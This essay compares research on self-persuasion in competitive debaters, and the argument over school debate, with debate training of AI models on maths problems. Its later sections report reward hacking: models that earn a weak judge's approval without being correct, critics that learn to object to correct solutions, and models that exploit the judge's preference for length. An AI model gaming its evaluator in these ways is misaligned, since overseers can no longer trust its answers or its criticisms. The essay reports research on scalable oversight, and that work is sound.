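Their 2021 manuscript reports surveys of 473 debaters from 58 countries about 19 motions at four British Parliamentary tournaments. The debaters filled in one survey after their fifteen minutes of preparation and another straight after the debate, before they knew who had won. The surveys measured three things.

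The first was belief in convenient facts. For a motion regretting the European Union's freedom of movement, debaters estimated the probability that more than 35 per cent of Britons in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages for the UK in the Schengen Area, Europe's passport-free zone. A share that high would help the side supporting the motion. Debaters also estimated how likely that side was to win at least half of the debates on the same motion in other rooms, which measured their faith in the case rather than in themselves. Finally, they chose one of nine possible splits of up to €10 between a neutral charity and one aligned with a side.

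| Measure | Gap between the sides before the debate | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that convenient facts are true | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Probability that the side wins in other rooms | 5.9 points | 7.9 points |
| Money for the aligned charity | 0.10 steps (not significant) | 0.20 steps |

The first gap appeared within fifteen minutes, when debaters could not do any research, so new evidence is unlikely to explain it. Debaters had thought mainly about their own side, and on average could name almost one more argument for it than against it. This imbalance accounted for about 14 per cent of the effect on factual beliefs and 44 per cent of the effect on confidence.

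An hour of listening to the other side didn't reliably close the gaps. The fall in the first row and the rise in the second are both small enough to be chance, and the later confidence figure comes only from the two online tournaments, where the gap was 6.9 points beforehand. The debaters had been listening, though, because the number of arguments they could name for the opposing side rose from 2.8 to 3.5 at those tournaments.

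Debaters' chance of winning a prize rose with the accuracy of their answers, but raising the prize from €5 to €50 had no clear effect either. On the second day of the online tournaments, the gap in factual beliefs was still about 80 per cent as large as it had been straight after the debates. The researchers couldn't contact debaters after the tournaments, so they don't know how long the gap lasted.

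The gaps in factual beliefs and confidence were each about a quarter of a standard deviation, compared with an average effect of 0.87 in the laboratory studies that Schwardmann and colleagues reviewed. Experience may reduce the gap in factual beliefs, which was 10.0 points among less experienced debaters and 4.1 among more experienced ones. The two groups barely differed on confidence. The gap in beliefs may also be smaller among experienced debaters because people who are hard to sway stay in debating longer.

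A shift of this size does little harm to accuracy by itself. The gap of about eight points at the online tournaments means that being assigned a side moved the average debater about four points. Because the direction is random, this takes some people closer to the truth and others further away. On average, it adds 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.0016, to the squared error.

Schwardmann and colleagues suggest a larger loss of accuracy. They compared debaters with the judges, who answered the same questions but had no side to defend. The chances of winning the prize imply an average squared error of about 0.345 for the debaters and 0.307 for the judges. That difference is more than twenty times what a four-point shift would cause, so unless assignment moved some debaters far more than others, most of it must have another cause, such as the judges' greater experience. Both groups would have done better by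 answering 50 per cent to every question, which gives an error of 0.25.

The disagreement may matter more than the lost accuracy. Two people with the same information ended up with different beliefs about the facts because they were randomly assigned different sides. A student who draws a new side every round will at least have their beliefs pushed in different directions, while a lobbyist who defends the same industry for twenty years may be pushed in the same direction every time.

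Debate also seems to have weakened debaters' political bias. Before the debates, they gave facts that favoured the proposition a probability 4.6 points higher when its politics matched their own. Afterwards the difference was 1.4 points. Both figures are uncertain, so the fall is only suggestive, but hearing a good case from the other side may reduce political bias even while debaters remain biased towards the side they were assigned.

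### The dispute over school debate

Critics of school debate worry that it teaches lasting habits. In *Are school debate competitions bad for our political discourse?* (2019), a New York Times essay reprinted in The Salt Lake Tribune, the philosopher Jonathan Ellis and the law student Francesca Hovagimian argue that debate rewards biased reasoning because debaters are assigned a side. They also argue that debaters learn to listen for points to attack rather than reasons to change their minds. They quote the philosopher W. V. Quine, who wrote that a good debater's strength lies in "his skill in defending a preconception come what may".

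They concede that preparing both sides can teach students that an opposing view has more to it than they thought, but object that students never have to decide what they themselves should believe. They prefer the Ethics Bowl, a competition in which a team receives a question, such as when the use of military drones is permissible, and defends whatever answer it has reached. Another team and the judges then question the team about its answer. The two teams may agree, and the judges reward clear reasoning and good responses to questions.

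Debaters reply that having to argue both sides is debate's best feature. Rusk and Razzak (2019), in *In Defense of Debate*, compare it to red-teaming, the military practice of having someone play the enemy to find a plan's weaknesses. A student who has to argue for cutting the federal debt will discover objections to her own views that her friends would never have raised. Even if she doesn't change her mind, she will know the strongest version of the opposing case. Rusk and Razzak admit that debate has a problem with "zero-sum gamesmanship", including fast speech, jargon and far-fetched claims that a policy will end in nuclear war.

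They also object that if Ethics Bowl teams can choose their answers, the teams will tend to choose ones that they and the judges already find agreeable, and nobody will have to defend the unpopular view.

Steiner and Panetta, who teach at the University of Georgia, say debaters have a reason to understand their opponents' case if they know they will have to defend it in a later round. They think debaters who argued only one side would become attached to it. They also dispute that debate reduces every issue to yes or no. For example, a team opposing the legalisation of recreational drugs can accept that the law should change and propose a better way to change it.

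One former debater wrote in America Magazine that the conventions of high school debate were enabling, and sometimes creating, a divisive culture. Others say debating made them humbler, because they felt certain of whichever side they were assigned, noticed the certainty fade after the round, and learned to distrust that feeling.

Schwardmann and colleagues' results support the critics' claim that defending a fixed conclusion biases the person defending it, at least for a day or so. They also fit the debaters' claim that people learn objections to their own views. As for humility, people in debating evidently know about the bias, but debaters still showed it. The judges at the online tournaments, who were experienced in debating, expected a gap of 10.5 points in factual beliefs, and the actual gap was 7.8.

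The tournaments didn't test the debaters' main argument, which is about switching sides, because each debater argued a given motion from one side only. In policy debate, a student argues both sides of the same question for a year, so the effects of arguing each side might cancel out. Steiner and Panetta cite studies by Rogers that found evidence that debaters become more socially tolerant, but greater tolerance doesn't necessarily make people's factual beliefs more accurate.

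The largest claims in the dispute, about debate's effect on politics, remain untested. Ellis and Hovagimian list Ted Cruz, Elizabeth Warren, Richard Nixon and Bill Clinton among the politicians who debated at school. These politicians might well have been combative or persuasive anyway. Schwardmann told Carnegie Mellon University that avoiding self-persuasion may take a more collaborative approach, which seems to support a format closer to the Ethics Bowl. But his experiments didn't include such a format, and Ellis and Hovagimian's essay offers no data on what Ethics Bowl participants learn.

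### Training a model to satisfy a weaker judge

When students learn from debating, researchers have to guess which part of it taught them. With an AI model, they can specify what the training rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. If a judge decides the reward, the model may learn to do the task well or to exploit the judge.

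Ansh Radhakrishnan's early work on training AI debaters, in 2023, produced no significant improvement in judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported a significant improvement. Both projects assigned the debaters sides on questions about a text and measured how often the judge chose the right answer.

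In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind asked whether the trained model itself gave better answers. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and reward hacking means earning more reward without doing the task better. The researchers trained a model on hard competition-style maths problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The judge stayed the same throughout training and could solve about two thirds of the problems by itself. The researchers knew the right answers but, in the main experiments, used them only to check the results.

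First they trained the model without an opponent. It wrote a solution, the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right, and the reward was the share of favourable votes. The model's accuracy rose for a while and then fell, but its rewards kept rising. It was learning to win the judge's approval in ways that didn't depend on being right. The judge's reviews also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

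In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which read the solution and argued against it before the judge voted. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The table shows the highest accuracy each kind of training achieved on problems the model hadn't trained on.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
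|---|---|
| Judge's votes, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge's votes, with a trained critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Adding the critic produced a modest gain of two percentage points, which closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training on the judge's votes and training on an answer key. The comparison is based on three training runs without a critic, four with one and a single run with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues estimated a 99.9 per cent probability that debate reached the higher peak, but they note that this estimate is too high because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

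They consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak. Without a critic, a developer would have to stop training at the right moment, and would have no way to identify that moment on a task with no answer key.

The researchers tested a weaker judge, which could not reason before it voted and had to respond in fewer than fifty words. A critic still helped this judge, and letting the solver reply helped further. With the normal judge, the reply had made no difference in preliminary tests.

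### What the critic learned

Most of the critics had instructions to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm any solution that was correct. They often did this early in training but rarely by the end, because the critic received a higher reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, whether or not it was correct. Critics instructed to find the strongest evidence against every solution ended up behaving the same way.

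When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, it was much less accurate at first, but the reward soon led it to ignore the instructions, and its accuracy peaked at about the same level as before. Apparently, it could win more easily by solving the problem than by defending a mistake.

Many of the trained critic's objections were useful, such as those about a skipped step or an unjustified claim. Others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. In preliminary experiments without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, though a subtle mistake may take more than that to explain. They think debate training leads players to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

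In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train critics in two ways. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions as right or wrong learned to do this reasonably well, but one rewarded only when the judge reached the right verdict improved slowly. The model therefore learned to recognise wrong solutions more easily than it learned to convince the judge that they were wrong. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were either too inconsistent for the critic to learn from or too hard to change.

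Learning to please the judge also carried over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics did. A model trained with the answer key earned much higher rewards on its training problems than on new ones, and this gap was smaller for models trained on the judge's votes. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, whereas a mathematical method may suit only a few problems. If so, limited practice against a flawed judge could teach a model habits that it uses everywhere.

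### When the critic objects to everything

Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained a solver and a critic on maths problems with a weaker judge, and the solver's accuracy rose. But the critic learned to make harsh objections whether or not it had found a mistake, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

A debate can train a solver well even when its verdicts are less accurate than a coin toss, which is how the solver could improve under such an unfair judge. Suppose the judge accepts 20 per cent of correct solutions and 5 per cent of wrong ones. A correct solution then earns four times as much reward on average as a wrong one, so the training favours correct solutions. But if three quarters of the solutions are correct, only 39 per cent of the judge's verdicts are right.

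Kenton and colleagues point out that Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which their model could solve before training, and limited how long it could reason. A critic that seldom meets a real mistake may gain little from looking for one. But the two teams also used different models, judges and length limits, so it isn't clear which difference mattered most. The critic had the same incentive in both experiments, since it gained from every rejection.

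It is also unclear whether the critic has to learn anything. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary tests, critics that stayed fixed during training brought no benefit. But Kenton and colleagues also cite Gould and colleagues (2026), who approximated training by generating many attempts and selecting the best. In that study, adding a critic improved accuracy, while optimising the critic as well added little.

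### Students and models compared

Kenton and colleagues' solver was much like an Ethics Bowl team, because it could give whatever answer it had reached and then faced criticism. The critic was more like a school debater, because it could earn a reward only by opposing the solution. Training made the solver more accurate and the critic less likely to acknowledge that a solution was right. This fits Ellis and Hovagimian's view that the harm comes from having to defend a fixed conclusion. But the solver did worse when it had no opponent, which fits the debaters' view that people reason better when they expect someone to attack their arguments.

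The experiments also suggest that organisers can't rely on telling debaters to care about the truth if the judges reward something else. People may face the same pressure. At the tournaments, debaters whose beliefs matched their assigned side got slightly higher marks, although the difference was only marginally significant. If it holds up, judges may be rewarding self-persuasion without meaning to.

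The comparison between the model and a student fails in several ways. The model trained against one judge whose weaknesses never changed, while a student meets dozens of judges, who can learn to recognise a trick and warn each other about it. Only the reward shaped the model's behaviour in training, but a student can also be curious about the topic or feel ashamed of winning with an argument she knows is bad. She also learns from her research, whereas the model could read only the problem and the other player's arguments. If students' reading caused most of the gains in Boston, experiments that isolate the effect of the judge's reward do little to explain those gains.

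The researchers also measured different things. Schwardmann and colleagues asked people what they believed and found that arguing for a side changed their beliefs. Kenton and colleagues measured the solver's answers but never tested whether the critic believed its own objections. The same model played both roles, and its solutions stayed accurate while its critiques became less fair. People are probably less able to keep the way they argue from affecting their own judgment, since the debaters' beliefs changed so quickly.

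A school could test this by giving three groups of students the same reading. One group would argue a single side of a question, another would argue both sides, and the third would choose its own answer and defend it under questioning. Some months later, all the students would give probabilities for factual claims about the topic, without an opponent or judge.
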